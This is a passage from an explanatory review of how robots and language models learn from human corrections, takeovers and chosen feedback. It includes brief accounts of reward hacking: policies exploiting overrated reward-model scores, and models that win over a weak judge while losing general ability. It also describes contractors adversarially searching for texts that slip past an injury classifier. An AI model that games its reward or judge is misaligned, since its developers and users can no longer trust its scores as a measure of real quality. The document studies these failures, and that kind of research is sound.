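Finally, someone has to be able to produce the situation. Mulligan assumes that a person can measure a starting position and recreate it, which is reasonable for a pen on a table. A robot working in a warehouse mostly has to take situations as they come and could at best choose which to learn from. Even in the laboratory, Zha and colleagues left table height out of their physical experiments because it was difficult to change, although Majumdar and colleagues found that it could ruin a policy's performance. Image editing can reveal such a weakness with little effort, but the teacher still needs a table of the right height to record the demonstrations. Image editing also misses changes that don't show in an image, such as a cup that looks the same but weighs twice as much.

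## Systems that collect corrections while the robot works

Outside the laboratory, the situations that a policy handles poorly arise while the robot works, and a teacher who wants examples of them has to be ready when they do. Several systems therefore collect corrections during ordinary runs and repeatedly retrain the policy on them.

### One takeover, step by step

*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024) describes a typical cycle for a group of robots that share a policy:

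1. People record demonstrations, and behaviour cloning produces a first policy.
2. Each robot works with this policy while a second network predicts whether the current state may lead to trouble.
3. If it predicts trouble, the system alerts a person, who watches that robot and decides whether to take over.
4. The person steers the robot past the difficulty and hands control back to the policy.
5. The computer stores the run and marks, for every time step, whether the person or the policy was in control.
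6. The learning algorithm retrains the policy and the warning network on the old and new data together, and the next round begins.

In simpler systems a person watches throughout, so there is no alert.

The marks in step 5 matter because a run with a takeover contains both the mistake and the correction, and plain behaviour cloning would copy both. The simplest solution is to discard the steps that the policy controlled. The remaining corrections may still have little influence because they are short. If the demonstrations contain 20,000 pairs of state and action and the corrections contain 2,000, the corrections make up about 9 per cent of the data. If the program draws half of every training batch from the corrections, each corrected pair appears ten times as often as a demonstrated one. This speeds up learning from the corrections, but it also gives more weight to any mistakes the person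 made while steering.

### HG-DAgger and the cost of watching

In the original DAgger, the teacher names the right action while the policy may still be in control. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argued that people are likely to give poor labels under these conditions. A driver who turns the wheel expects the car to turn. If the car follows the policy instead, the steering seems to lag, and the driver may turn the wheel too far.

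In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), a person decides when to take over and then has full control until handing it back. The recorded actions are therefore real steering whose effects the person can see, unlike the mouse labels that Laskey's students gave from video. HG-DAgger's policies did better than those from DAgger and behaviour cloning in a simulated and a real driving task. The method also learns a threshold for a risk score based on the policy's uncertainty, which helps predict where the finished policy will be reliable.

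These systems require an operator to watch the robot constantly. Suppose a task takes one minute and the policy fails in one run out of 20. The operator then watches for 20 minutes to collect one correction, which may last 15 seconds. In the same time she could have recorded perhaps 15 full demonstrations, including the time to put the objects back. If the policy improves until it fails in one run out of 100, each correction takes 100 minutes of watching.

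Many comparisons give each method the same number of corrections or recorded steps, so they don't count this waiting time. That matters less if the robot is doing useful work and someone has to supervise it anyway.

### Four ways to change the teacher's job

Later systems try to get more from each takeover or make takeovers less work for the operator. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) prescribes what the operator does after taking over. *VR-DAgger* (Zurbrügg, Portela and colleagues, 2026) lets the policy run unattended and shows the operator clips of its failures. *RoboPocket* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) works without the robot and draws the policy's intended path on a phone. *Easy-IIL* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) has a program do most of the steering.

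| System | What the teacher sees | What the teacher does | Work it saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | The robot at work | Decides when to take over, then steers | Labelling without control |
| RaC | The robot, with a heatmap of familiar gripper positions | Steers back to a familiar state, then completes the current step | Supervising the rest of a corrected run |
| VR-DAgger | Three short clips from a failed run | Picks a moment and completes the task from there | Watching whole runs |
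| RoboPocket | The policy's predicted path | Follows the path or demonstrates a better one | Setting up and supervising a robot |
| Easy-IIL | The robot, under the control of the policy or a program | Takes over when failure is close | Most of the steering |

### RaC: go back, then correct

When a robot misses the collar of a shirt with a hanger, Hu and colleagues ask the operator to back the hanger away to a position familiar from the demonstrations before inserting it. Operators would naturally keep going from where the robot missed until the hanger is in. The run ends as soon as the correction is complete.

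The reasoning is that going back takes less precision than going forward. A hanger can hover near the collar in many positions, but few positions count as a correct insertion. A policy should therefore need fewer examples to learn the retreat, and once it can retreat, it can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the policy recovers from a failed attempt with probability *r*, its chance of eventually succeeding is

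*p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)*r*)

With *p* = 0.5 and no ability to recover, the robot succeeds half the time. With *r* = 0.8, it succeeds 83 per cent of the time, even though each insertion attempt is no more likely to work. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the robot has time for them. If the policy makes the same error in locating the collar every time, retrying does not help.

Operators did not follow this pattern unprompted. In a simulated assembly task, their takeovers contained between three and ten steps forward for every step back. With the rule, the ratio was between one and two. To help operators, a program tracks the gripper through the overhead video of the first demonstrations and displays a heatmap of where it has been. The heatmap shows them the well-covered area to return to, whereas other coverage displays direct people towards the gaps.

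The operators steer with virtual-reality controllers. While they hold down a side button, the arm copies their hand movements from its current position, so they don't first have to match their hand to the arm's position. Releasing the button returns control to the policy.

The second rule ends the run after a correction, because later steps would otherwise start from a state the person arranged. In simulation, this rule improved results even without the first rule.

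In the shirt task, the final policy succeeded in 78 per cent of 60 tests after training on five hours of data. Hu and colleagues compare this with an earlier project, ALOHA Unleashed, which reached 75 per cent with 5,345 demonstrations, or about 89 hours assuming one minute each. The two projects used different robots and policies, so the 18-fold difference in data doesn't measure the effect of the corrections. In Hu and colleagues' own experiments with the shirt, RaC reached the same success rate as full demonstrations with at most half as much data. It also did better than HG-DAgger-style corrections.

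Even the twofold advantage is probably smaller when measured in human time. The budget excluded runs that the policy completed alone, although they were added to the training data and an operator had to be ready to step in. If the policy succeeded 78 per cent of the time, she would watch 78 uncounted runs for every 22 she corrected.

Hu and colleagues also found that policies from later rounds both retried and succeeded more often. Those policies had trained on more data of every kind, so the correlation doesn't show how much of the improvement came from retrying.

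### VR-DAgger: clips from failed runs

VR-DAgger runs the policy unattended in a simulator, so nobody has to wait while it runs. After a failed run, a program finds the three moments when the policy was least certain, measured by how much its outputs varied under dropout, and cuts a two-second clip around each. The operator watches the clips in a headset and picks the one that most needs correcting. The simulator returns to that moment, and she completes the task with her own hand movements, which the software translates into robot hand movements.

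The run is already known to have failed, so the program uses the policy's uncertainty only to locate the cause. It can still miss a mistake that the policy made with low uncertainty, and the clips may then show only the later moments when uncertainty was high.

Zurbrügg and colleagues compared three ways of collecting 150 examples. One used only demonstrations. The other two started with 50 demonstrations and added 100 corrections. In one of these, the operator watched whole failed runs, and in the other, the operator reviewed clips. Each pair of success rates in the table lists standard starting positions first, then harder ones from which nobody had collected corrections.

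| Simulated task | Demonstrations only | Whole runs | Clips | Seconds per correction, whole runs | Seconds per correction, clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a pan on a burner | 50% / 30% | 67% / 34% | 72% / 36% | 20.5 | 12.5 |
| Open a drawer | 93% / 79% | 97% / 92% | 97% / 86% | 17.4 | 9.7 |
| Turn a valve | 98% / 84% | 99% / 98% | 97% / 92% | 19.0 | 10.1 |

Averaged over the six conditions, the two kinds of correction were about equally useful, at 81 per cent for whole runs and 80 per cent for clips. Clips cut the time per correction by 39 to 47 per cent. An operator with a fixed amount of time could therefore make 1.6 to 1.9 times as many corrections, though the experiment did not test how much they would improve a policy.

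The comparison with demonstrations is unusually fair because the two took nearly equal human time. A correction from clips took only 0.7 to 2.3 seconds longer than a demonstration, so 100 of them added at most four minutes. The corrections raised average success from 72 to 80 per cent.

This efficiency depends on the simulator, which can restore any moment of a run exactly. With a physical robot, someone would have to put the pan back where it was when the policy became uncertain. Zurbrügg and colleagues have not yet tested their policies on a physical robot.

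### RoboPocket: correcting a policy without a robot

In RoboPocket, the teacher holds a gripper shaped like the robot's, with a phone attached to it. The phone sends its camera image to a server, where the current policy predicts the next movements. Within 150 milliseconds, the screen shows these movements as a trail of virtual coins overlaid on the real scene and tilted to show how the gripper would turn. If the trail leads to the wrong block, the teacher demonstrates the right movement. The server adds this correction to the data and draws half of each training batch from corrections. A few minutes later, the phone shows the updated policy's predictions.

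Fang and colleagues compared this with corrections on a physical robot. Each policy started from 100 demonstrations of sorting coloured blocks, received 50 corrections, and then ran 20 test trials on a robot arm. With continuous retraining in both cases, the policy corrected by phone scored 0.91 out of 1 and the policy corrected on the robot scored 0.88, a difference too small to rank them. Corrections took less time by phone, averaging 55.7 seconds each compared with 91.5 on the robot, so 50 corrections took about 46 minutes instead of 76.

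Because the equipment is portable, four people could also correct a shared policy in four different rooms. The first policy, trained on 25 demonstrations per room, scored 0.52 in one of them. Twelve corrections there raised its score to 0.81. Another 36 in the same room raised it only to 0.86, while the average in the other three rooms rose from 0.76 to 0.87. When the extra 36 came from the other rooms instead, the original room's score stayed at 0.81 and the average elsewhere rose to 0.93. As in the calculation with two halves of a table, the first few examples from a weak region helped the most.

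A predicted path cannot show everything that might go wrong. For example, it may lead exactly to a cup that the robot then grips too weakly to lift. The states also come from the person's hand movements, so they may differ from the states the robot would reach by itself. Fang and colleagues therefore do not claim DAgger's theoretical guarantees.

### Easy-IIL: a program that does most of the steering

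Easy-IIL needs only one full human demonstration. An assistant program compares the current camera image with the one from that demonstration, works out how the object has moved, and shifts the recorded movement to match. If the demonstration shows how to hang a cup that stands on the right, the program can hang one that stands on the left. The program records nine more demonstrations this way, and a policy trains on all ten.

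In four further rounds, the policy and the program share control. Before each block of eight actions, the computer chooses at random between them, and the program's share falls from 70 per cent in the first round to 24 per cent in the fourth. The program always has control close to an object, where precision matters most. The human takes over only when a failure is imminent. Training excludes the actions that the policy chose.

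Zhang and colleagues tested this on two simulated tasks with ten participants and on two physical tasks with five of the same participants. They compared it with HG-DAgger and with IWR and Sirius, which give human corrections extra weight. Its average success rate differed from those of the other methods by less than four percentage points, and people using it supplied only about a ninth or a tenth as many actions.

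Participants also rated the work as much easier. The researchers averaged six ratings, including mental demand, physical demand and frustration, on a scale from 0 to 100. For the physical tasks, the average was 29 instead of 63 for hanging a cup, and 38 instead of 82 for putting a toy duck into a cooker. Participants had to steer the robot less, but they still had to watch every run.

This system targets corrections less closely than the others because its program takes over at random moments or near objects, whether or not the policy is doing badly. Only the human's rare takeovers respond to a visible problem. The method also suits rigid objects better than a towel, which changes shape as it moves.

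With 30 recordings, the policy did no better than the assistant program alone. The policy succeeded in 90 and 86 per cent of tests in the two simulated tasks, while the program succeeded in 92 and 89 per cent. With 80 recordings, the policy beat the program, succeeding in 98 and 94 per cent of tests.

### Corrections and practice at Physical Intelligence

All these systems learn by imitation. Larger projects combine takeovers with reinforcement learning, in which the policy also learns from the results of its own attempts. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, RECAP, from the company Physical Intelligence. RECAP trains a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Some runs are unattended, and in others an expert can take over. People mark each run as a success or a failure.

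A second network learns from these marks to predict how many steps remain until the task is complete. If it predicts 200 steps, it should predict 150 fifty steps later. If it predicts 120 instead, the robot's actions have gained 30 steps. If a shirt has slipped and it predicts 260, they have lost 110. A program labels actions as positive if their gain exceeds a threshold, and as negative otherwise. The policy trains on all the actions with the label as an extra input, and in use it always receives the positive label. Human corrections always count as positive, on the assumption that experts correct well.

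Compared with the same policy after training on demonstrations, RECAP more than doubled the number of successful runs per hour in two tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso. The failure rate fell by about half. Three narrower experiments help to show where such gains come from:

- **T-shirts and shorts.** Two rounds of 300 runs, with no corrections, raised the number of successful folds per hour by 50 per cent.
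- **A shirt that had to lie collar up.** Two rounds of 600 runs, again without corrections, produced a policy that succeeded 97 per cent of the time from a starting position in which the earlier one often failed.
- **Cardboard boxes.** Each round combined 600 unattended runs with 360 that included takeovers. Output fell after the first round and had doubled after the second.

Reinforcement learning accounts for all of the first two improvements. The third could have come from reinforcement learning or from the corrected runs, because the experiment did not include a policy trained without those runs. The collar experiment also shows that a robot can remove a specific weakness by practising from a difficult start, while a person only judges the results and resets the scene.

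Amin and colleagues use corrections to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it would be unlikely to find alone. Corrections don't make the robot faster, and their quality varies even among experts because taking over interrupts what the robot was doing.

### Sixteen robots and eight tasks

*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares corrections with reinforcement learning most directly. The experiments used 16 two-armed robots on four shelf-stocking tasks and four tasks lasting three to five minutes, such as making tea. Each method that learned from new runs had four hours, or about 60 hours of robot time across all the robots.

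The paper's own method, LWD, first applies reinforcement learning to old data, including failed runs and recordings of people deliberately exploring failures. It then continues with new runs, some of which contain human takeovers. The scores below are averages, and a perfect score is 1.

| Training | Shelf tasks | Long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
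| HG-DAgger | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| RECAP | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| LWD, old data only | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| LWD, with new runs | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

For the long tasks, the score is the average over the steps of the task, and a step that needed a second try gets half a point. A run with one failed step out of six scores 0.83, so a score of 0.91 doesn't mean the robots completed 91 per cent of their runs.

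HG-DAgger improved on demonstrations by 9 points, just under half of LWD's 19. It gained 12 points to LWD's 15 in the shelf tasks, but only 5 to LWD's 23 in the long tasks. Imitating successful behaviour was therefore nearly enough for short tasks, but it produced less than a quarter of LWD's improvement in long ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning can trace a failure at the end of a long task back to an early step. They also suggest that people's corrections were inconsistent, which may be why HG-DAgger's score for making tea fell from 0.64 to 0.60. Length can't be the whole explanation, because HG-DAgger scored 0.90 and LWD 0.92 in packing shoes, which is also a long task.

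These fractions don't measure how much corrections contributed. The HG-DAgger policy also trained on runs that the robots completed successfully, so those runs may account for some of its 9-point gain. LWD gained 12 of its 19 points before any new runs. The other 7 came after new runs that included corrections, but without a version of LWD that had no takeovers, we can't tell how many of those 7 depended on a person stepping in. RECAP learned only from unattended runs in this study and reached the same average as HG-DAgger, which partly answers the question of whether a person was needed.

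The comparison also matched robot time but not human time. Supervising 16 robots for four hours takes much more attention than marking their runs as successes or failures afterwards, and the same people could instead have collected more demonstrations. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) takes the other approach, with up to 96 robots improving a shared policy without any new actions from experts.

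### Taking over too late

A person can respond to a problem only after it becomes visible. Suppose a robot's hand begins to drift at second 6 of a run, the operator notices at second 7.5, and she has control at second 8.5, after the hand has knocked over a cup. Her correction shows how to pick up the fallen cup, but not how to approach it without knocking it over. The counterfactual demonstrations in Ankile's trial fill this gap by repeating the task from the beginning.

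RoboPocket lets people correct a policy earlier because it shows them the predicted path before anything moves along it. In a separate test with the coloured blocks, some users followed the predicted path until the policy succeeded or went wrong, while others could request a new prediction at any moment and correct it immediately. The second group took 39.1 seconds per useful correction, compared with 75.7 for the first, and the two groups' policies scored about the same.

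When a person takes over late, the recording also includes the robot's bad actions before the takeover, here from second 6 to second 8.5. HG-DAgger and RaC discard these actions. RECAP keeps them and can label them negative if the predicted number of remaining steps rises. This is one way reinforcement learning can make up for slow human reactions.

However, a network that learns from results may rate the drifting hand as safer than it would be with nobody there, because runs that the person rescues end in success. Wang and colleagues found that passing rewards back over many steps at once worked less well on new runs than on old data, and they name the mixture of human and robot control as a possible reason.

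The number of takeovers is an imperfect guide to where the policy is weak because it also depends on the operator's attention and patience. An operator who is tired or has come to trust the robot may step in less often even though the policy has not improved.

Experts steered the robots in most of these projects, so the results may not carry over to ordinary users. Fang and colleagues gave ten volunteers, some with little experience, a ten-minute introduction and asked each for a few corrections. The volunteers' data covered about the same range of scenes as the researchers' own, but nobody compared policies trained on the two sets. An expert's corrections can also make a policy worse. When an expert studied videos of a robot failing to fold a towel and then recorded corrections, the policy's score fell from 0.73 to 0.50. With corrections made on the phone, where people could see what the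 current policy was about to do, the score rose to 0.88.

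## Experiments with language models and learned reward functions

A reward model is a network that predicts how highly people would rate a piece of behaviour. Developers use it to train robots and language models with far more ratings than people could supply. In the robot experiments, a person could see a missed grasp or a dropped pen because the learned model produced movements, but a reward model produces only a score. Reward models can have weak regions too, and these are harder to avoid. A robot drifts into unfamiliar states by accident, whereas training steers a policy towards whatever the reward model overrates, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

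### ReQueST: questions about imagined behaviour

In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) looked for situations with too few examples before an agent acted in the world. Their method, ReQueST, first learns from recorded runs how an environment looks and changes. It then generates short sequences of behaviour, and a person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. The labels train a reward model made of four networks, and the method generates new sequences. When the person is satisfied with the reward model, an agent uses it to plan its actions.

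To invent a sequence τ, the program searches for the one with the highest value of

J(τ) + λ log *p*(τ)

Here J measures how useful the question would be, *p* is how likely the sequence is in the real environment, and λ sets how much realism counts. ReQueST asks one question for each of four versions of J:

- **Uncertainty** is high where the networks in the ensemble disagree.
- **High predicted reward** brings up behaviour that the model may be overrating.
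- **Low predicted reward** adds unsafe examples, which ordinary runs seldom contain.
- **Novelty** is the distance from sequences the person has already labelled.

In one experiment, an agent had to cross a square to a goal without entering a trap. During training it always started in the lower left corner, far from the trap, but in the final test it started in the upper right, close to the trap. The first demonstrations had led up and to the right towards the goal, so the early reward model predicted even higher reward beyond it. The questions about high predicted reward were therefore about the upper right corner, where the label "neutral" corrected the mistake. The finished model recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. Two other methods could ask only about places the agent reached from its training start, so their models never learned about the trap, and their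 agents failed 75 per cent of the time.

Much of this advantage came from being able to ask about any place. When Reddy and colleagues let a program pick places at random from the whole square, ReQueST's only remaining advantage was that it learned faster. The same was true in a test with handwritten digits. A car-racing game was the only test in which the four objectives still produced a clearly better result than random questions. Similarly, in the simulated trials with the nut and peg, covering the space evenly accounted for more than half of the gain over random starts.

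No single objective was the most useful in all three tasks. Leaving out the uncertainty questions hurt performance with the digits and in the square. In the racing game, leaving out the low-reward questions hurt most, because they supplied the rare examples of a car off the road. Novelty helped with the digits at first, but later questions were wasted on images that were new to the program but showed the same few digits. Questions had to be realistic in the racing game, while the agent in the square could learn about the trap only from questions that ignored what was reachable.

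The users in these tests were all simulated and answered from the true reward function, so strange images could not confuse them. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) repeated the approach with real people and a three-dimensional environment. Training involved about a tenth as many unsafe acts as reinforcement learning typically does. The method still assumes that people can recognise unsafe states.

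### People searching for a classifier's mistakes

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) had people choose the questions, which a program does in ReQueST. Their system continued short stories, and a classifier had to block any sentence in which a character was injured. Letting such a sentence through counted as a mistake.

The researchers trained the first classifier on 166,210 labelled texts, mostly from fan fiction. Contractors then wrote texts that described an injury but still received a low score. A language model paraphrased these to produce more, and in a third round the contractors used software that helped them see what affected the score and suggested changes. After each round, the researchers added the new texts to the training set, removed an equal number of ordinary ones, and trained a new classifier. By the end, 11 per cent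 of the training texts came from these rounds.

The table gives the average time a contractor needed to find one more mistake.

| | First classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Without the software | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the software | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Accuracy on ordinary texts did not change. In a test on 100,033 of them, the first and final classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 that contained an injury. Both also blocked about a quarter of the harmless texts because the researchers had set a very cautious threshold.

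There were only two misses on the ordinary test to begin with, so it could show almost no improvement. A region this rare hardly affects the total error, so the case for targeting it depends on how much harm a single mistake could do.

Longer search times are evidence that the classifier improved, but they don't measure how safe it was. The failures that contractors found later were often borderline, such as a sentence that only implied an earlier death. When the researchers used the same software, they found more serious failures, partly because they searched in different ways. The final training set also contained about a quarter more injurious texts than the first. The researchers didn't train a comparison classifier on that many extra injurious texts from ordinary stories, so some of the improvement could have come from seeing more injuries of any kind.

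Texts that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, so most of its remaining weaknesses were already present in the earlier classifiers but had not been found. This is evidence against the worry that new examples make a classifier worse elsewhere.

### Choosing which answers to compare

Language models usually learn people's preferences from comparisons. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. If a reward model gives the answers scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the standard assumption is that the person prefers the first with probability

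*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

If a reward model gives two responses the same score, the predicted chance that a person will prefer the first is 50 per cent, and it rises to 88 per cent if the first scores 2 points higher. Developers can generate far more pairs of responses than people can label, so they want to pick the pairs whose labels would improve the model most.

Choosing pairs with *p* close to 0.5 may select pairs whose two answers are equally good. Suppose every network in an ensemble predicts 0.5 for one pair, while half predict 0.1 and half predict 0.9 for another. The average is 0.5 for both pairs, but the variance is zero for the first and 0.16 for the second. A label for the second pair would show which half of the ensemble is closer to the truth. The first pair resembles the obstacle that a teacher can pass on either side, where more labels would not show that one side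 is better.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used this variance to choose comparisons. For each prompt, a language model with nine billion parameters wrote 16 answers, and the program selected the pair on which 100 small networks disagreed most. When a prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral", and the least informative was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

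With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched ordinary training with 200,000. This tenfold reduction in labels cannot be attributed to pair selection alone, because the ordinary method also collected all its comparisons from the original model without updating it. A version that updated the model continually but picked pairs at random also did much better than ordinary training. The selection rule added a further improvement, which the paper shows only as a curve. The paper's projected thousandfold reduction at a million labels is an extrapolation. In all the experiments, the labels came from a larger reward model fitted to real human choices, rather than directly from human raters.

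Disagreement says nothing about whether the chosen pairs resemble each other. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, combined uncertainty with coverage. Write **d** for the difference between two answers in the network's internal representation. Their rule picks the set of pairs with the largest determinant of

Σ *p*(1 − *p*) **d** **d**ᵀ

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 when both answers are equally likely to win, but only about 0.01 when one has a 99 per cent chance of winning. The determinant is large only if the differences point in many directions, so 50 versions of the same comparison add little. In tests with three language models and two datasets, this rule and a variant that also counts earlier comparisons performed better and varied less from run to run than rules based on uncertainty or coverage alone. Reward models again supplied the labels.

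### Good pairs for judging and good pairs for writing

A comparison that helps a reward model may be a poor one for training a language model directly. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested both uses on the same data in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. For each prompt they had answers from 30 language models, and each selection rule picked one pair to compare. They then trained a reward model on the pairs and, separately, a language model to favour the preferred answer in each pair. The table shows gains in percentage points over the starting model, with a large language model as the judge.

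| Pair chosen | Language model, four tests | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Greatest uncertainty | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers likely to be the best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| One likely good, one likely bad | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Same large and small model every time | 13.7 | 10.0 |

The researchers estimate that differences below 0.8 points in the first column and 2 points in the second could be due to chance. Choosing by uncertainty was therefore no better than choosing at random for the reward model and clearly worse for the language model. Melikidze and colleagues think the rules that select pairs with large gaps succeeded because those pairs give a clearer signal. If two answers are about equally good, training pushes the model towards one and away from the other for little reason.

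The method in the last row always pairs an answer from a large model with one from a small model of the same family and assumes that the large model's answer is better, so it uses no human labels. It still had the highest average for training the language model, which complicates the case for asking people at all. Evidently a pair can be useful for training even when anyone could have guessed which answer a rater would prefer, and then the rater contributes little. For training the reward model, the method did far worse than random pairs, which suggests that variety matters more there.

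### When random choice is as good

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from choosing which pairs of responses to label. Its selection rule first picked the prompts on which the model was least certain what to write, then the pairs whose responses differed most in quality, as implied by the model itself. With the same number of labels, models trained on the selected pairs won no more comparisons than models trained on random pairs, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long. The result held for several small models and for judges ranging from weak to strong.

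The exception was Gemma-2B. When it was trained on random pairs to avoid harmful answers, some runs collapsed, and its accuracy on general tests fell by an average of 10 or 12 points, depending on the judge. Its accuracy hardly changed when it was trained on selected pairs. Selection can therefore make training more stable even if it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

Oh and colleagues also found models that won over 90 per cent of comparisons scored by a weak judge while their scores on general tests fell by more than 10 points. The models had learned to score well with that judge, the kind of failure ReQueST's high-reward questions are meant to expose.

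Oh's result may differ from Melikidze's because the answers came from different sources. Melikidze could select pairs with large gaps in quality from the answers of thirty very different models, while Oh's pairs all came from the model in training. Answers from the current model are also the text equivalent of states the learner visits, so Oh's random pairs already had the advantage that such states gave in the cluttered scenes. But Asghari's pairs came from the current model too, and selecting pairs still helped. Asghari and Oh used different selection rules, and Oh and colleagues tested only one, on models with at most seven billion parameters.

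Other results are just as uneven:

- *ActiveDPO* (2025) reports that its own rule beat random choice on every model tested, while a rival rule did well on Gemma but worse than random on Llama-2.
- In Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos's *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025), pairing answers as in a Swiss chess tournament, with a preference for informative matches, did best when labels were few.
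- *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) compared 256,000 selected examples with as many random ones for a model that judges steps of reasoning. The selected examples were harder to fit and produced a better model.
- For text summaries, *Loss-Based Active Learning for Neural Abstractive Summarization* (2026) found the clearest advantage with 150 examples. In one larger test, random choice needed 1,600 examples to reach 90 per cent of full performance, fewer than any other method.

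As random examples accumulate, they fill many of the gaps that selection would have targeted first.

### DAgger with a language model as the teacher

A language model that works as an agent has the same problem the robot originally had. When the model repairs a program, it searches files, edits code and runs tests over many turns, and a wrong edit early on leads to situations that are not in any expert's recording.

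*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, May 2026) applied DAgger to this problem. At each turn, either the student or a stronger teacher, picked at random, acted. The teacher acted less often as training went on but labelled every turn. The teacher was a language model with 30 billion parameters, not a person.

The student models had four and eight billion parameters and trained on real software problems. The table shows the share they solved of 466 other problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test.

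| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning from test results | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Copying the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Teacher's guidance on the student's own runs | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger, taking turns | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger beats the best older method by 3.9 points for the smaller student and 3.6 for the larger, or about 17 or 18 problems each. Either difference alone could be partly due to chance, but both students improved, and they also improved on a separate set of 100 problems. The reinforcement-learning runs used fewer training problems, so that row is a weaker comparison.

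A second measurement gives more direct evidence that DAgger reduced distribution shift. Li and colleagues let each 4B student work alone and measured how much its choices differed from the teacher's in the situations it reached. For the student that copied the teacher's runs, this difference fell from 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to about 0.126 with further training, while for the DAgger student it stayed near 0.10.

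Early help from the teacher also improved results. After 3,000 training samples, the DAgger student solved 20 of 100 test problems, compared with 13 for the student that received guidance only on its own runs. A weak student working alone soon gets stuck, as Ross's Mario player did.

The fifth row of the table covers a single handover. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) had earlier trained agents on runs of this form, which resemble a human takeover more closely than alternating turns do. A person could plausibly finish a run that an agent has begun, but could not label every turn at the rate needed. If a run has 30 turns and a programmer needs two minutes to read the situation and write the next command, labelling one run takes an hour. The automatic teacher in the cluttered scenes also supplied labels faster than a person could.

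### Regions of text have no coordinates

A teacher can see that the left half of a table is empty and put a cup there, but text has no similar layout to show where examples are missing. "She fell onto the bed" and "She fell onto the rocks" differ by one word, yet only the second is likely to describe an injury. Two long stories may fool a classifier for the same reason even if they share no words.

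Programs avoid this problem by measuring distance in a network's internal representation, as Shen and colleagues do. The measure depends on the quality of that representation, and they acknowledge that their method needs an informative one. If the network has not learned to separate beds from rocks, the two sentences lie close together in the representation and the program detects no gap between them. ReQueST's repeated digits show the opposite error, because the images were far apart by the program's measure but looked much the same to a person. A teacher also cannot look at a space with thousands of dimensions and point to the empty part.

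People can still use trial and error to find kinds of text that a model handles badly, as Ziegler's contractors did, but they can't tell how much remains unsearched. A person teaching a robot has a fair idea of how it performs across the whole table after trying 100 cup positions. With text, the researchers found more serious failures in a part of the space of possible text that the contractors had hardly searched.

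### Raters on unusual inputs

People often disagree about which of two language model answers is better, but rarely about whether a robot has picked up a cup. A program that selects uncertain or unfamiliar cases for human feedback will tend to choose the ones people find hardest to judge.

Suppose a rater misjudges 10 per cent of ordinary comparisons but 30 per cent of unusual ones. To judge unusual pairs with 90 per cent accuracy, a developer would need a majority vote of nine such raters, even if their errors were independent. An unusual pair would then have to be worth nine ordinary ones to justify the extra labels. More votes don't help if the raters share a misunderstanding.

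Ziegler and colleagues had two people check each text from the software-assisted search and a third settle disagreements. Researchers can also choose the rater as well as the question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics involved, describes methods that send each comparison to the person whose expertise should help most.

When a model and a person disagree, the model is not always wrong. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) examined pairs where human choices conflicted with computed quality scores. Models trained on the scores for those pairs did better than models trained on the human choices. This means that a human label on a disputed pair is weak evidence, but it doesn't prove the people wrong, since a test of quality may reward the same things as the scores.

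Most of the experiments on choosing comparisons avoided the problem by using a model as the judge. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), an exception, compared several methods of learning rewards for simulated control tasks, mainly with artificial labels that always favoured the run with the higher true reward. With those labels, its own method of choosing questions matched or beat the others on most tasks. But when the labels came from a crowd of real people, none of the methods learned the rewards well, and none did better with chosen questions than with random ones.
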